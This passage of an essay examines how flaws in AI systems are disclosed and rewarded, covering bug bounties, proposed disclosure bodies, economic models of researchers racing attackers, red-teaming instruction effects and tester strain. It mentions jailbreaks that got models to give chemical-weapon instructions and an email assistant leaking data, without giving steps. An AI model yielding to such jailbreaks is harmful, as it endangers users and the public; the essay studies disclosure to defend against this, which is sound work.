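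Someone who finds a flaw has to do a lot of unpaid paperwork to protect everyone. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The companies may still do nothing. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier team that told several companies an invisible change to text could fool their language systems. The team got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

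### Three proposals

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues want researchers to use a standard flaw report. It would include the system's name, the time of the test, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, and the policy it violates. For a flaw in a model's answers, it should also include how often the bad answer appears. That figure would have helped Petra, since a triager who knows that her attack works in 3 of 20 tries is less likely to give up after five. The report would come with rules of conduct, including doing no harm to users, protecting their privacy and reporting responsibly.

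They also want companies to open disclosure programmes that borrow from bug bounties. These would accept reports of safety problems and biased output as well as security flaws, and people could report anonymously while still discussing the repair with the company. The programmes would also offer safe harbour, which some of the same researchers had already called for in 2024. Under Longpre and Appel's version, a company could take legal action only if it had evidence that the researcher had broken the rules.

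Their most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, a shared body that would pass each report to everyone who can help fix the flaw. These might include the supplier of the training data, the model's developer, the makers of apps that run on it, and government agencies. The public would be told after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of that delay and handle requests to extend it. Petra could report her email attack once and leave the center to work out which other assistants might have the same weakness.

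Such a center would have to keep its files secure, because a list of unfixed flaws that work on several companies' models would be valuable to criminals. It would also need the companies to cooperate. FLARE-AI, a shared reporting form that some of the same researchers have since built, could send reports to only a few organisations when it launched.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, propose a similar body for jailbreaks. It would also grade their severity, pay bounties with the companies' money, and publish how long each company takes to fix reported flaws. Publishing those times might do the most good, since a company that ignores reports would look worse than one that acts on them.

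Johnson, policy director at Columbia University's Knight Institute, notes that the 34 authors urge governments, when buying AI, to favour systems that outsiders have evaluated. This would give companies a commercial reason to allow outside testing, and so partly make up for their weak incentive to protect strangers.

### How companies invite researchers

Companies often describe outside testing as a public service when they ask for help. OpenAI tells people who report flaws that they will "play a crucial role in making our technology safer for everyone". Its first bounty announcement, in 2023, opened with its mission to create AI that benefits everyone. Anthropic has thanked the security community for "helping us make AI systems safer", and its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page asks the public to "help us improve AI safety" by reporting universal jailbreaks related to biological threats.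 The bounty platform Bugcrowd calls flaws in AI systems "societal" issues as well as technical ones.

OpenAI was a little more candid when it raised its top bounty in March 2025, saying that the research helps it "protect users and maintain trust". Trust is worth money to a company that sells subscriptions. Protecting users and maintaining trust usually go together, but they can diverge when a flaw would embarrass the company if it became public but hurts few of its users, or when a flaw hurts many strangers without anyone noticing.

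The bounties also cover less than the invitations suggest. The "everyone" in the invitations presumably includes people with foreign names, but OpenAI would pay Petra nothing for reporting the biased career advice.

### Whether outsiders find the right flaws, and companies fix them

Outside testing protects the public only if testers find flaws that hurt people and if companies then fix them. Piao and colleagues give supporters some reason to worry about the first condition. They compared companies' policies with 320 incidents involving AI products and with research from the main security conferences. Most incidents concerned content safety, such as harmful or false output, while both the companies and the academics concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. Of the policies that dealt with AI flaws, 71% included prompt injection in their scope, 45% included harmful output and 17% included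 hallucination (a model stating false things as fact).

Supporters can reply that researchers look where companies welcome them, so broader programmes would bring in more useful findings. This is probably part of the explanation. But academics, who don't need a company's bounty to choose their topics, had the same preference, so outsiders may share more of the insiders' blind spots than supporters assume. The incident figures are also biased, since journalists and users can easily report an offensive answer but may never notice a data theft.

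Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Google is less optimistic and says that such problems require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples.

Companies don't always fix the flaws they could fix. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several leading developers before release. He finds that even with his contacts, companies dispute how severe a flaw is, set their own timetables and don't guarantee to act. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, and if nobody read the email, his work protected no one.

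### Motive and conduct

Longpre suggested to Stanford HAI that nobody is better placed to find flaws than neutral outsiders "who only want AI that works". The obvious objection is that he infers a good motive from a good result. Petra's report may protect thousands of people even if she only wanted the money. Longpre also said in his talk that some people post flaws on social media so that nobody else publishes first, which suggests that they want the credit and may not be neutral.

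Supporters can give up the claim about motives and keep most of the argument, because the safe harbour that Longpre and Appel propose depends on whether a researcher followed the rules. Suppose a rival of Petra's who cares deeply about privacy copies a stranger's inbox to prove how easy it is. Petra, who wants the $1,500, uses only her own accounts and tells the company first. The safe harbour should cover Petra but not her rival, and a company can check their actions far more easily than their motives.

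This reply supports protection better than it supports thanks. People normally feel more grateful to someone who meant to help them than to someone who helped by accident. Motive could also affect which flaws researchers look for. If Petra only wants to be paid, she will work on account takeovers, and someone else will have to look for biased career advice.

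## The view that money and curiosity are enough

The view that money and curiosity are enough holds that most ethical hackers are like Petra, who likes puzzles and wanted the money, and that there is nothing wrong with this. People buy bread without wondering whether the baker wants to feed them. The public needs somebody to find and report flaws, and on this view ordinary rewards will get people to do it.

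### Hackers before bounties

People were taking computer systems apart for fun long before anyone paid them for it. The journalist Steven Levy called their values the "hacker ethic" in *Hackers* (1984), which begins with programmers at MIT around 1960. Hackers distrusted authority and believed that everyone should have access to computers, that information should be free, and that skill mattered more than degrees or job titles.

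The hacker ethic is partly public-spirited, since free information helps everyone. But under it hackers were mostly meant to explore and share, and they weren't expected to look for dangers to the public. The ethic also fits badly with modern bounties. The kind of hacker Levy described would be unlikely to accept Anthropic's rule that participants in its jailbreak bounty must keep a jailbreak secret even after the company has fixed it.

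Curiosity still motivates researchers, who list fun and learning among their reasons in a survey that Wachs cites. But it can also get people into trouble. "My crime is that of curiosity," Loyd Blankenship wrote in a 1986 essay after his arrest. Curiosity might lead Petra to test the email assistant, but it might equally lead her to open a stranger's inbox, so the programme needs rules against that.

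Raymond (1997), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, made the best-known argument that volunteers can produce good software without being selfless. He ran the project for a small email program called fetchmail to test ideas about why Linux, a free operating system built by thousands of volunteers, had succeeded. He compared the Linux world to a market of "selfish agents" who worked for their own satisfaction and for a reputation among other hackers, and he counted altruism as a form of ego satisfaction. That goes too far, because if helping strangers is selfish whenever the helper enjoys it, no behaviour could count against the theory.

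His remark about documentation is more useful. Programmers hate writing instructions for their software, yet Linux volunteers wrote a lot of good documentation. If recognition can get people to do that, it might also get them to do dull testing, such as the long series of paired questions needed to prove bias.

### Whether more people find more flaws

Raymond wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people examine a program, every fault will be easy for somebody. People use software in different ways and have different skills, so each new person may notice something the others missed. They hardly need to coordinate, and none of them needs to be thinking about the public.

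Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, tested the idea on 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne. The number of flaws found grew roughly as the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many findings. This supports Raymond, but the comparison is between different programmes, and buggier software or bigger bounties could attract more researchers and also produce more findings. The count also gives trivial and critical flaws equal weight.

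Each researcher found only a limited number of flaws in any one programme. To see why researchers move on, Maillart and colleagues multiplied the total reward for a given number of findings by how often researchers reached that number. On their fitted curves, the result for ten findings is about 65% lower than for one within a single programme, but about 55% higher across all programmes together. A researcher who only wants money should therefore try many companies' products, and researchers did tend to do this. Each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at each existing programme.

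So self-interest spreads researchers across many products without anyone directing them, but not necessarily to where the public most needs them. An AI assistant that has had a bounty for three years may have far more users than one launched last week, but the new one probably has more easy flaws left to find.

Raymond's argument is also weaker for AI systems than for Linux. Linux users could read the source code and suggest a repair, whereas most people who test a commercial chatbot see only its answers. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, told Raymond that finding a problem was harder than understanding it, but for jailbreaks, understanding the problem may well be harder.

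### A race between researchers and attackers

Economists have a more exact version of the argument. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, model a company that announces a bounty, after which researchers and attackers decide how hard to search for the same severe flaw. Only the first to find it gets anything. The full model also covers minor flaws and the software's release date, but the race for severe flaws needs only these symbols:

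| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n, m | The number of expert researchers and the number of attackers |
| K | The probability that the released software contains a severe flaw |
| α, μ | How hard each researcher searches, and how hard each attacker searches |
| P, Q | The chance that a particular researcher, or a particular attacker, finds the flaw first |
| p | The bounty |
| r | What the finder's gain in reputation is worth to them |
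| W | What an attacker expects to earn from the flaw |
| c, d | How costly effort is for a researcher and for an attacker |
| L | The company's loss if an attacker finds the flaw first |

A researcher's expected payoff is:

K × P × (p + r) − cα²/2

The first part is the chance that there is a flaw and that this researcher finds it first, times the bounty plus the reputation. The second part is the cost of the effort, which quadruples when the effort doubles. An attacker's payoff has the same form:

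K × Q × W − dμ²/2

Researchers in this model want money and recognition, and attackers want money. Neither formula has a term for altruism.

Gal-Or and colleagues use more than one formula for the chance of being first. The easiest to work with is the one that Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, restate before they extend the model to include the cost of handling reports. For an attacker, it comes to:

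Q = 1/(n + m) × μ / (average effort of everyone else in the race)

Suppose three researchers and one attacker are looking for the same flaw. If all four work equally hard, each has a 25% chance of finding it first. Now suppose a higher bounty gets each researcher to work 20% harder, while the attacker's effort stays the same. The attacker's chance falls to 1/4 × 1/1.2, or about 21%. A simpler calculation, in which each person's chance is their share of the total effort, gives 1/4.6, or about 22%. Either way, the effect is modest. By the first calculation, all three researchers would have to work twice as hard to halve the attacker's chance.

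In the paper's main version, a researcher's best level of effort is:

α = K(p + r) / ((n + m)c)

Effort is therefore proportional to the bounty plus the value of the reputation. Suppose the bounty is $1,500 and Petra values the public credit at $500, for a total of $2,000. To get 20% more effort from her, the company has to add $400 to the bounty. Real researchers may respond less, since Oyama and colleagues cite an estimate from HackerOne data that higher bounties have only a weak effect on the supply of reports.

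The company gains because it swaps a chance of a large loss for a smaller payment. If an attack would cost it $1 million, reducing the attacker's chance from 25% to 20.8% saves about $42,000 on average. The higher bounty is worth offering if it adds less than that to the expected bounty bill. Gal-Or and colleagues prove that a bounty programme always raises the company's expected profit when it is "feasible". This is less surprising than it sounds, because "feasible" means, among other things, that the company's best choice is to offer a positive bounty, and a company that would lose money on bounties wouldn't offer any. They also note that the fixed costs of running a programme could outweigh the gain.

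Altruism would help in this model, but the company could offset part of its effect by offering a smaller bounty. For every extra dollar that researchers gain in reputation, the company's best bounty falls by 50 cents. If Petra also valued protecting strangers at $400, and this worked like reputation, the company could offer her $200 less, and she would still have $200 more reason to search than before.

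The model also counts against Raymond's argument for large crowds. More competitors mean a smaller chance of winning, so each researcher makes less effort. If three researchers are competing with one attacker and four more researchers join, the number of competitors rises from four to eight and each makes half the effort. The number of researchers has more than doubled, from three to seven, but their combined effort has risen by only a sixth. Gal-Or and colleagues find that a company that can choose whom to invite should invite fewer experts than there are attackers. Their formula gives about five experts for ten attackers.

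Maillart and colleagues' data suggest the opposite, perhaps because real researchers don't all look for the same flaw. A lawyer and a penetration tester testing the same chatbot may hardly compete. When a product has many different flaws, as AI systems generally do, Raymond's argument for a large and varied crowd seems stronger. For a bounty on one narrow target, such as a biology jailbreak, a smaller group makes more sense.

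### Why honesty still matters

The model leaves out altruism but depends on honesty, because Gal-Or and colleagues assume that researchers never become attackers and that everyone in a bounty programme follows its disclosure rules. Suppose a criminal offers Petra $10,000 for the leak in the email assistant. If she cared only about money and puzzles, and didn't expect to get caught, she would accept.

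Supporters of this view can admit this and still have a good case, because honesty is much more common than public spirit. Plenty of people who would never volunteer would still refuse to sell a neighbour's house keys to a burglar. Petra also has selfish reasons to stay honest. A bounty is legal income, she can put the credit on her CV, and she doesn't have to find a criminal and trust him to pay.

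Those advantages shrink when companies treat researchers badly. Maillart and colleagues recommend making it easy to report a flaw and get paid, so that researchers have less reason to sell it on the black market. If Petra waits four months for a reply and then has to argue about the severity rating, the $10,000 will look more tempting. A company that relies on researchers' self-interest should at least pay them promptly.

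### Harm that costs the buyer nothing

A more serious problem is that the company paying the bounty decides which flaws are worth money. In Gal-Or and colleagues' formula for the best bounty, each extra dollar the company itself would lose in an attack adds 50 cents to the bounty. An extra dollar of harm to other people adds nothing unless the company also loses money through a fine, a lawsuit or lost customers. The researchers acknowledge that their model leaves out users' losses, so their finding that bounties raise profit doesn't show that bounties are large enough to protect the public.

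This would explain why OpenAI pays well for reports of critical security flaws but nothing for reports of biased career advice. A breach would be expensive for the company, but biased advice is unlikely to cost it much, since the people affected would rarely know that others got better answers.

Curiosity might fill some of the gap, because nobody has to pay for it. Twitter users noticed the bias in the photo-cropping tool before anyone offered a prize. But Piao and colleagues found that academics, who are free to choose their topics, share the companies' preference for technical vulnerabilities. People may be more curious about clever attacks than about whether a chatbot gives slightly worse answers to somebody else.

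### When a broker buys the flaws

The buyer's interests can also make a paid market harmful to the public. In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, Kannan and Telang (2005) compared two ways of handling flaws in ordinary software. In one, a coordinator like CERT/CC accepts voluntary reports, pays nothing and warns everyone. In the other, a private broker pays researchers for flaws and sells protection to subscribers. Several firms, including iDefense, had started doing this.

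In this model, paying researchers makes them search harder, and attackers search less because they have less chance of finding a flaw first. (In the main version of Gal-Or and colleagues' model, attackers search just as hard, but researchers beat them to the flaw more often.) But once the broker's subscribers are safe, it can leak the flaw. Attackers then target everyone else, which makes a subscription more valuable and lets the broker charge more. Kannan and Telang knew of no legal liability for such leaks at the time.

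The broker also prefers to serve only some users at a high price. With the figures Kannan and Telang assume for users' losses, its most profitable fee attracts only a third of users. The other two thirds have less to lose individually, but they account for about 30% of the possible losses. Kannan and Telang conclude that this unregulated market is almost always worse for users than the unpaid coordinator. It can be worse even when the coordinator is useless because nobody voluntarily reports anything to it.

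A ban on leaks improves the market. The broker then does better than the unpaid coordinator when few people report flaws for free, but worse when many do, because users pay the broker high fees for protection the coordinator would provide for free. This counts against the view that money is enough, since replacing a free system with a paid one can leave the public worse off where enough people are willing to report flaws without pay.

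The result doesn't apply directly to AI companies' own bounties, since OpenAI, for example, gains nothing by leaking a flaw in ChatGPT. It would better fit a security firm that bought jailbreaks and sold filters against them, because the firm might sell more filters if people kept jailbreaking unprotected chatbots.

### Paying for what companies won't

Defenders of money and curiosity have a good reply to both problems: someone else can pay. Kannan and Telang prefer a publicly funded body that pays researchers for flaws and then warns everyone for free. When voluntary reports are scarce enough to make paying worthwhile, this body does better than both the unpaid coordinator and the broker. That result follows partly from their assumption that the body aims to minimise total losses, and a real agency might be slow or badly run. But it shows that the broker's interests were the problem, and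 that paying researchers can work well when the buyer wants to protect everyone.

AI already has some outside sponsors, such as the US Department of Defense and the nonprofits that have run bias bounties. Customers can pay too. Gal-Or and colleagues mention businesses that invite testing of software they buy, though their model doesn't cover this. A hospital could offer $5,000 for evidence that its new chatbot gives worse medical advice to patients who write in poor English. The patients would benefit even if Petra took the money without caring about them.

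Somebody still has to care about the patients, though, or at least have a reason to act as if they did. It might be the hospital, a charity's donors or the voters who fund an agency. The argument shows only that the researchers don't need public spirit, not that nobody does. That is still useful to know, because a few public-spirited sponsors are probably easier to find than thousands of public-spirited researchers.

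Repairs are harder for outsiders to buy. In Kannan and Telang's model, users who hear about a flaw can protect themselves. People who use an AI assistant that runs on the company's servers can stop using it, but they can't fix it, and quitting isn't an option for a stranger whose phone number the model has memorised. A sponsor without influence over the company might pay Petra for an excellent report that changes nothing. A hospital that threatens to cancel its contract has a better chance of getting the chatbot fixed.

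## The view that companies gain most

Critics of bug bounties accept that users benefit when a company fixes a flaw like the leak Petra found. They argue that the company benefits far more, because it gets skilled work without employing anyone and decides which faults people look for. It can also advertise the product as tested, whatever it does with the results.

### How hackers became "ethical"

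In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could post a security flaw in full detail. The main alternative was to tell CERT (now CERT/CC), which might remove some details and publish a vague advisory. Many people on Bugtraq believed in *full disclosure*, the practice of publishing flaws so that users could defend themselves and software makers couldn't ignore the problem. Opponents said this helped attackers and amounted to extortion.

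Goerzen and Coleman, in *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), use archives and dozens of interviews to show how full disclosure helped hackers become respectable. A hacker who explained a flaw in public looked less like a criminal and more like a researcher. Hackers also worked with journalists, staged publicity stunts and began to call themselves white hats if they worked within the law, black hats if they were willing to break it, and gray hats if they were somewhere in between. A blogger on the security site Shostack + Friends Blog, who was present for much of this, thinks they captured the history well.

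Microsoft was the hackers' favourite target. In March 1997 Jeremy Allison, a free software developer, released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, and Microsoft said this was not a security flaw. That summer, Microsoft employees had dinner in Las Vegas with three of the company's loudest critics. One called it a "good first effort", and another said he had nearly walked out after seven minutes. By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company later hired some of its former enemies. A member of the hacker group L0pht told Goerzen and Coleman that the new policy was "If you can't beat them, hire them" (*From subversives to CEOs*).

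Some hackers got good jobs from this, and Microsoft got their skills and fewer public attacks. Users presumably got safer software. But full disclosure had also given hackers a way to pressure a company that ignored them, and a researcher who accepts a bounty's secrecy rules gives up most of that leverage. Goerzen and Coleman add that the hat labels hide an open question about whose security hackers are protecting, and from what. A white hat who keeps a company's servers safe may do nothing for people harmed by the company's product.

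*The regimes of ethical hacking* (2025) traces the change from full disclosure to coordinated disclosure and then to bounties. It agrees that bounties turned hacking partly into gig work, but rejects "simple cooptation by corporate interests" as an explanation, because hackers and companies shaped the rules together. Some hackers pioneered bounty programmes. Still, most people who now look for bounties in the evenings didn't negotiate with Microsoft in the 1990s, and the change may work less well for them than it did for the hackers who did.

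### Paying only the first finder

Ellis and Stevens, in *Bounty Everything* (2022), call bounty hunting piecework. Hackers they interviewed earn money per bug, on terms that vary widely between companies, and lack the job security and system access of a company's own security staff.

Companies also usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. Suppose five researchers each spend 40 hours looking for the same leak, and Petra, who finds it first, gets $1,500. The company has paid $7.50 an hour for 200 hours of searching. A security firm charging $150 an hour would have worked ten hours for the same money, and would have charged for them even if it had found nothing. The other four researchers get nothing, even if they found the leak a day later. Petra can't predict what she will earn next month, while a company that receives hundreds of reports a year can predict its total bill fairly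 well.

The company doesn't get 200 useful hours for its $1,500, though. For *The platformization of cybersecurity*, Plantin and Hurel (2025) interviewed 13 people who manage bounty programmes for companies. The managers described duplicates, reports outside the scope and the output of automatic scanners as "noise", and one called the noise their worst problem. Managers also have to find the colleague responsible for the faulty system and persuade them to fix it. Some pay extra for clear reports, or pay for useful findings that the rules exclude.

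Companies also have a good reason not to pay the full bounty for every duplicate, since Petra could then give her report to ten friends and they could all collect. But a company could split the reward between everyone who reports a flaw before the fix, or pay a small fixed sum for honest duplicates. That would cost little and make researchers' income depend less on luck.

The rewards are very unequal. Plantin and Hurel cite earlier research in which a few people reported bugs often and earned well, while the vast majority earned little or nothing. Katie Moussouris, HackerOne's former chief policy officer, has said that even skilled bounty hunters "rarely make a good living by Western standards". According to Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money*, most of the work goes to younger people in countries where living costs are much lower.

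The obvious reply is that bounty work is voluntary. Petra can test whatever she likes at eleven at night and stop when she is bored, which few employers would allow. Someone with a salary may not mind an unpaid evening, and $200 buys more in some countries than in others. Perrig (2024) notes in *Ready to Hack* that bounty platforms are also a way into a security career.

But critics can also find an answer in Perrig's fieldwork in Switzerland. The platforms introduce companies to hackers who were already looking for work, but they also create new hackers through video tutorials, standard routines, contests and rankings. The platforms charge a fee on each transaction, so they gain from a busy market even if newcomers mostly compete for the same easy bugs. Perrig adds that there is a standard way to rate how severe a flaw is, but not how much work it takes to find, so badly set prices can lead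 researchers to ignore subtle flaws.

Ellis and Stevens go further and suggest that badly designed bounties can "perpetuate a world full of bugs", because companies can release products early and often and rely on cheap outside labour to find the faults. This is plausible, but interviews with hackers can't show what companies would do without bounties. They might test more before release, or release the same product and leave the bugs in it.

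*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* gives figures that slightly favour bounties. Firms with a bounty programme had nine major breaches in 2019 and eight in 2020, while breaches at firms without one rose from 71 to 97. Firms with bounties probably also spend more on security in other ways, so the bounties may not explain the difference. *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* (2024) accepts that bounties are gig work but still rates them above building more testing into software development and above having governments buy critical flaws. This judgement is qualitative, but it is right to compare bounties with the alternatives, because a programme can be unfair to researchers and still leave users safer than they would be without it.

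### Companies choose the questions

Whoever organises a test also influences what it finds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions differed in thirteen ways, including length, the kinds of harm mentioned and whether they gave examples.

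They then took real instructions from five organisations, including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, and had a language model rewrite them into 45 sets. Each set covered harm to people's autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm, at one of three levels of detail. For each set, an AI attacker made 100 attacks on each of five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another AI system judged the answers, of which 20,812 were usable.

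| Instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Name only a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Name a narrower kind | 16.1% |
| Name one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

Examples made the biggest difference, but the evidence for this is weak because whether a set of instructions had examples depended on which organisation wrote the original, and something else about those originals may have helped. The evidence on the kind of harm is better because the researchers varied it deliberately. In their statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change in the model under attack multiplied them by 1.31. These changes would raise a success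 rate of 17% to about 20% and 21% respectively. The kind of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the model, though neither effect was huge.

A company could therefore make a model look safer without changing it. On one well-guarded model, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions mentioned only physical harm, compared with 5.3% when they asked specifically how to make the poison ricin. The lower figure may well reflect good work by the developer, who had reason to guard against poisons first. But someone who saw only the ricin result would underestimate how often the model gives other kinds of dangerous help.

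The experiment doesn't show that companies choose instructions to get flattering results. Human testers may also react differently to a badly written brief, or ignore it. Feffer and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger AI attacker, however, and found the same patterns. They conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions behind it. Some organisations publish their instructions in full, while others report that they did red-teaming without saying what the testers had to do. In a 2024 survey subtitled "Silver bullet or security theater?", Feffer and others had already argued that AI red-teaming lacked structure and standards.

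Public events have a similar limit. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and observed three such events. They found that the public can usually only test systems that companies have already built. Someone at an event might show that a benefits office's chatbot gives bad advice, but would have no say in whether the office should use a chatbot at all. Singh and colleagues ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". They also credit the events with teaching participants how AI systems fail.

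A company chooses which questions bounty researchers work on by setting the bounty's scope and rewards. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the safety bounties of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as too narrow. Google, for example, pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products, but nothing for getting a model to produce forbidden content. It also pays more for a flaw in its search engine than for a similar one in NotebookLM, its research assistant. The difference is reasonable if more people use the search engine, but it also fits Google's commercial interests.

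The post also objects to OpenAI's requirement that an attack work at least half the time, since a terrorist group would need a jailbreak to work only once. At the time of writing, OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded six findings, and the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the program's minimum. The writer suspects that OpenAI may be trying to pay as little as possible, but thinks it more likely that its systems are already fairly robust. Outsiders can't tell, because a company would make few payments either if its systems had few flaws or if it rejected good reports. The post sensibly recommends publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons, and letting people without a track record qualify through a test environment.

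### When managers want the defenders to win

Testers can also find serious flaws that their employer doesn't want to hear about. *Organization Matters* includes several such cases from China. One team testing weather software paused the sensors that supplied data to its AI system. Managers had liked the team's earlier, more entertaining results and considered using them for publicity, but this one made them furious. They ordered the testers to stop because they wanted the "blue team", the defenders, to win. The defenders could not fix the flaw, which was in the basic design. Another tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that letting the blue team win would save trouble.

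This is partly because testing often starts late. Eleven of the 17 people interviewed said it began only after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes began just before release, when a major repair is expensive. The testers also often had little power to insist on repairs. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

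Some organisations had testers work through checklists. One outside expert received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and tried to get a government chatbot to use them. This test can show whether the chatbot avoids those terms, but it can't detect bad advice given to a patient in acceptable language. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry on AI safety, because regulators would then target someone else.

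These accounts show that organisations sometimes suppress or narrow their tests, but not how often, since the sample is small, most of the testers had less than a year's experience, and companies elsewhere may behave differently. In a better example, a company testing a therapy chatbot arranged for a human counsellor to help any test users who showed signs of distress.

Outsiders can't easily detect suppressed results. Gillespie and colleagues point out that developers present red-teaming as proof of their public responsibility, while the public knows very little about how the testing is done. A company that told its testers to go easy could publish the same statement about testing its product as a company that fixed every flaw.

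### The strain on testers

A tester may have to talk like a racist for hours to find out whether a chatbot will write racist propaganda. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that this can be worse than moderating content, because the tester helps create the disturbing material as well as reading it. They cite interviews by Zhang and others in which testers described bad sleep, intrusive thoughts and guilt, and some said they felt worse about themselves the better they were at the job.

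Pendse and colleagues did not study any testers themselves, and much of their evidence comes from other kinds of work. They cite a survey of 188 content moderators in which 93% had moderate to severe distress. They also describe a virtual-reality experiment in which people showed signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman, although they knew she didn't exist. The stress was weaker when she communicated only by text, as most chatbots do. Testers in an Anthropic study, however, felt positive about their tasks. The work clearly hurts some people, but this evidence doesn't show what share of testers it hurts.

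The burden may also fall unevenly. One woman interviewed for *Organization Matters* said that her company had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, because managers thought women were less likely to quit. Most of the companies described in those interviews offered no formal psychological support.

Pendse and colleagues take their remedies from other professions. Actors have routines for leaving a role behind, and testers could similarly use a separate computer profile for hostile conversations and talk to colleagues afterwards. Managers could vary assignments, pay former testers to support current ones, and tell testers which safety features resulted from their work.

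Nobody has shown that these measures work for AI testers. Content moderators were less distressed where mental health services were available and where they talked to colleagues, but using the services made no significant difference. Counselling may still help, since the people who seek it may be more distressed to begin with. Some moderators avoided counsellors because they feared their employer would hear what they said.

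Peer support is cheap, but many testers work on short contracts without health insurance, and secrecy agreements can make them afraid to speak openly. Pendse and colleagues therefore also recommend more stable jobs and an organisation like the American actors' union, which could negotiate recovery time and health cover across companies. Bounty researchers would be harder to help this way. Petra has no employer to give her a day off after a bad session, and she isn't paid for the session if somebody else reported the flaw first.

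## What researchers say moves them

Petra's liking for puzzles is an *intrinsic* motivation because she finds the work itself rewarding. Her wish to earn the bounty is *extrinsic* because the work is a means to something else. The two can interfere with each other. Some researchers argue that paying people for a task makes them less willing to do it later for free, according to *The impact of an employee's psychological contract breach on compliance* (2023). If a company paid Petra for jailbreaks for a year and then stopped, she might do less testing than if it had never paid her.

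A wish to protect strangers is harder to classify. It is strictly extrinsic, since Petra would be testing for the strangers' safety and might find the work dull. But Inie and colleagues count concern about harm as intrinsic, along with curiosity and fun. So "intrinsically motivated" testers may enjoy the work or want to help, and only wanting to help supports the claim that they work for the public.

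### Bounty researchers

The most careful evidence on bounty researchers comes from Akgul and colleagues. In 2019 they asked 56 researchers to list everything that attracted them to bounties or put them off. They reduced the answers to 54 factors, ten of them benefits, and had another 159 researchers rate how much each factor mattered. They also interviewed 24 people about their reasons.

They didn't average the ratings, because the step from "moderately important" to "very important" may be bigger or smaller than the step from "very" to "extremely". Instead they looked only at which of two factors a person rated higher. From all these comparisons they estimated a *worth* for each factor. The worths of the ten benefits add up to about 1, and the chance that a researcher prefers benefit A to benefit B is:

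worth of A / (worth of A + worth of B)

| Benefit | Worth | Listed unprompted (of 56) |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | 42 |
| Learning | 0.170 | 32 |
| Enjoyment or challenge | 0.140 | 20 |
| Legal safe harbour | 0.118 | 4 |
| Flexible work | 0.095 | 16 |
| Career | 0.091 | 11 |
| Community | 0.071 | 3 |
| Altruism | 0.062 | 5 |
| Reputation | 0.048 | 14 |
| Merchandise and other non-cash rewards | 0.013 | 4 |

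For money against altruism, the formula gives 0.191 / (0.191 + 0.062), or about 0.75, which means researchers would choose money about three times in four. They would choose money over learning only 53% of the time. If the same rule held for choosing one favourite from all ten, about 19% of researchers would choose money and 31% would choose learning or enjoyment. These results fit fairly well with the view that money and curiosity are enough.

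Bounty researchers may still care about the public. A worth shows only how a benefit ranks against the others, so altruism could score 0.062 even if most people rated it fairly important. The score may also be low because Akgul and colleagues asked about the benefits of bounties, and someone who wants to protect strangers may not think of that as a benefit to themselves.

Some factors also rank differently in the two columns of figures. Only 4 of the 56 people listed safe harbour, yet it came fourth in the ratings. Akgul and colleagues suggest that researchers mostly notice it when it is missing, and six interviewees said they wouldn't consider a programme without it. Fourteen people listed reputation, but it came second to last in the ratings. Some of its value may be counted under money and career, since five interviewees said a good reputation brings invitations to private programmes.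 People may also be reluctant to admit that they want status.

Eight of the 24 interviewees said something mattered more to them than money. One reported flaws whether or not anyone paid, because "I just want to make companies secure." Another looked for programmes that pay nothing, because flaws in them are easier to find.

When researchers choose between programmes, scope matters more to them (0.156) than reward (0.120). Most interviewees preferred a broad scope because it gives them more places to find flaws. Three paid most attention to the rewards for low and medium flaws because they didn't expect to find a critical one.

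Most participants in the rating survey don't earn much from bounties. Of the 115 who gave their yearly bounty income, 33 made less than $1,000 and 90 made less than $30,000. Only 12 made $75,000 or more. Over half of all 159 participants spent under ten hours a week on the work. Someone who works five hours a week and makes $1,000 a year earns less than $4 an hour. The money may go further for the 64 participants who lived in South Asia, and others may hope to earn more later, but at that rate enjoying the work probably matters too.

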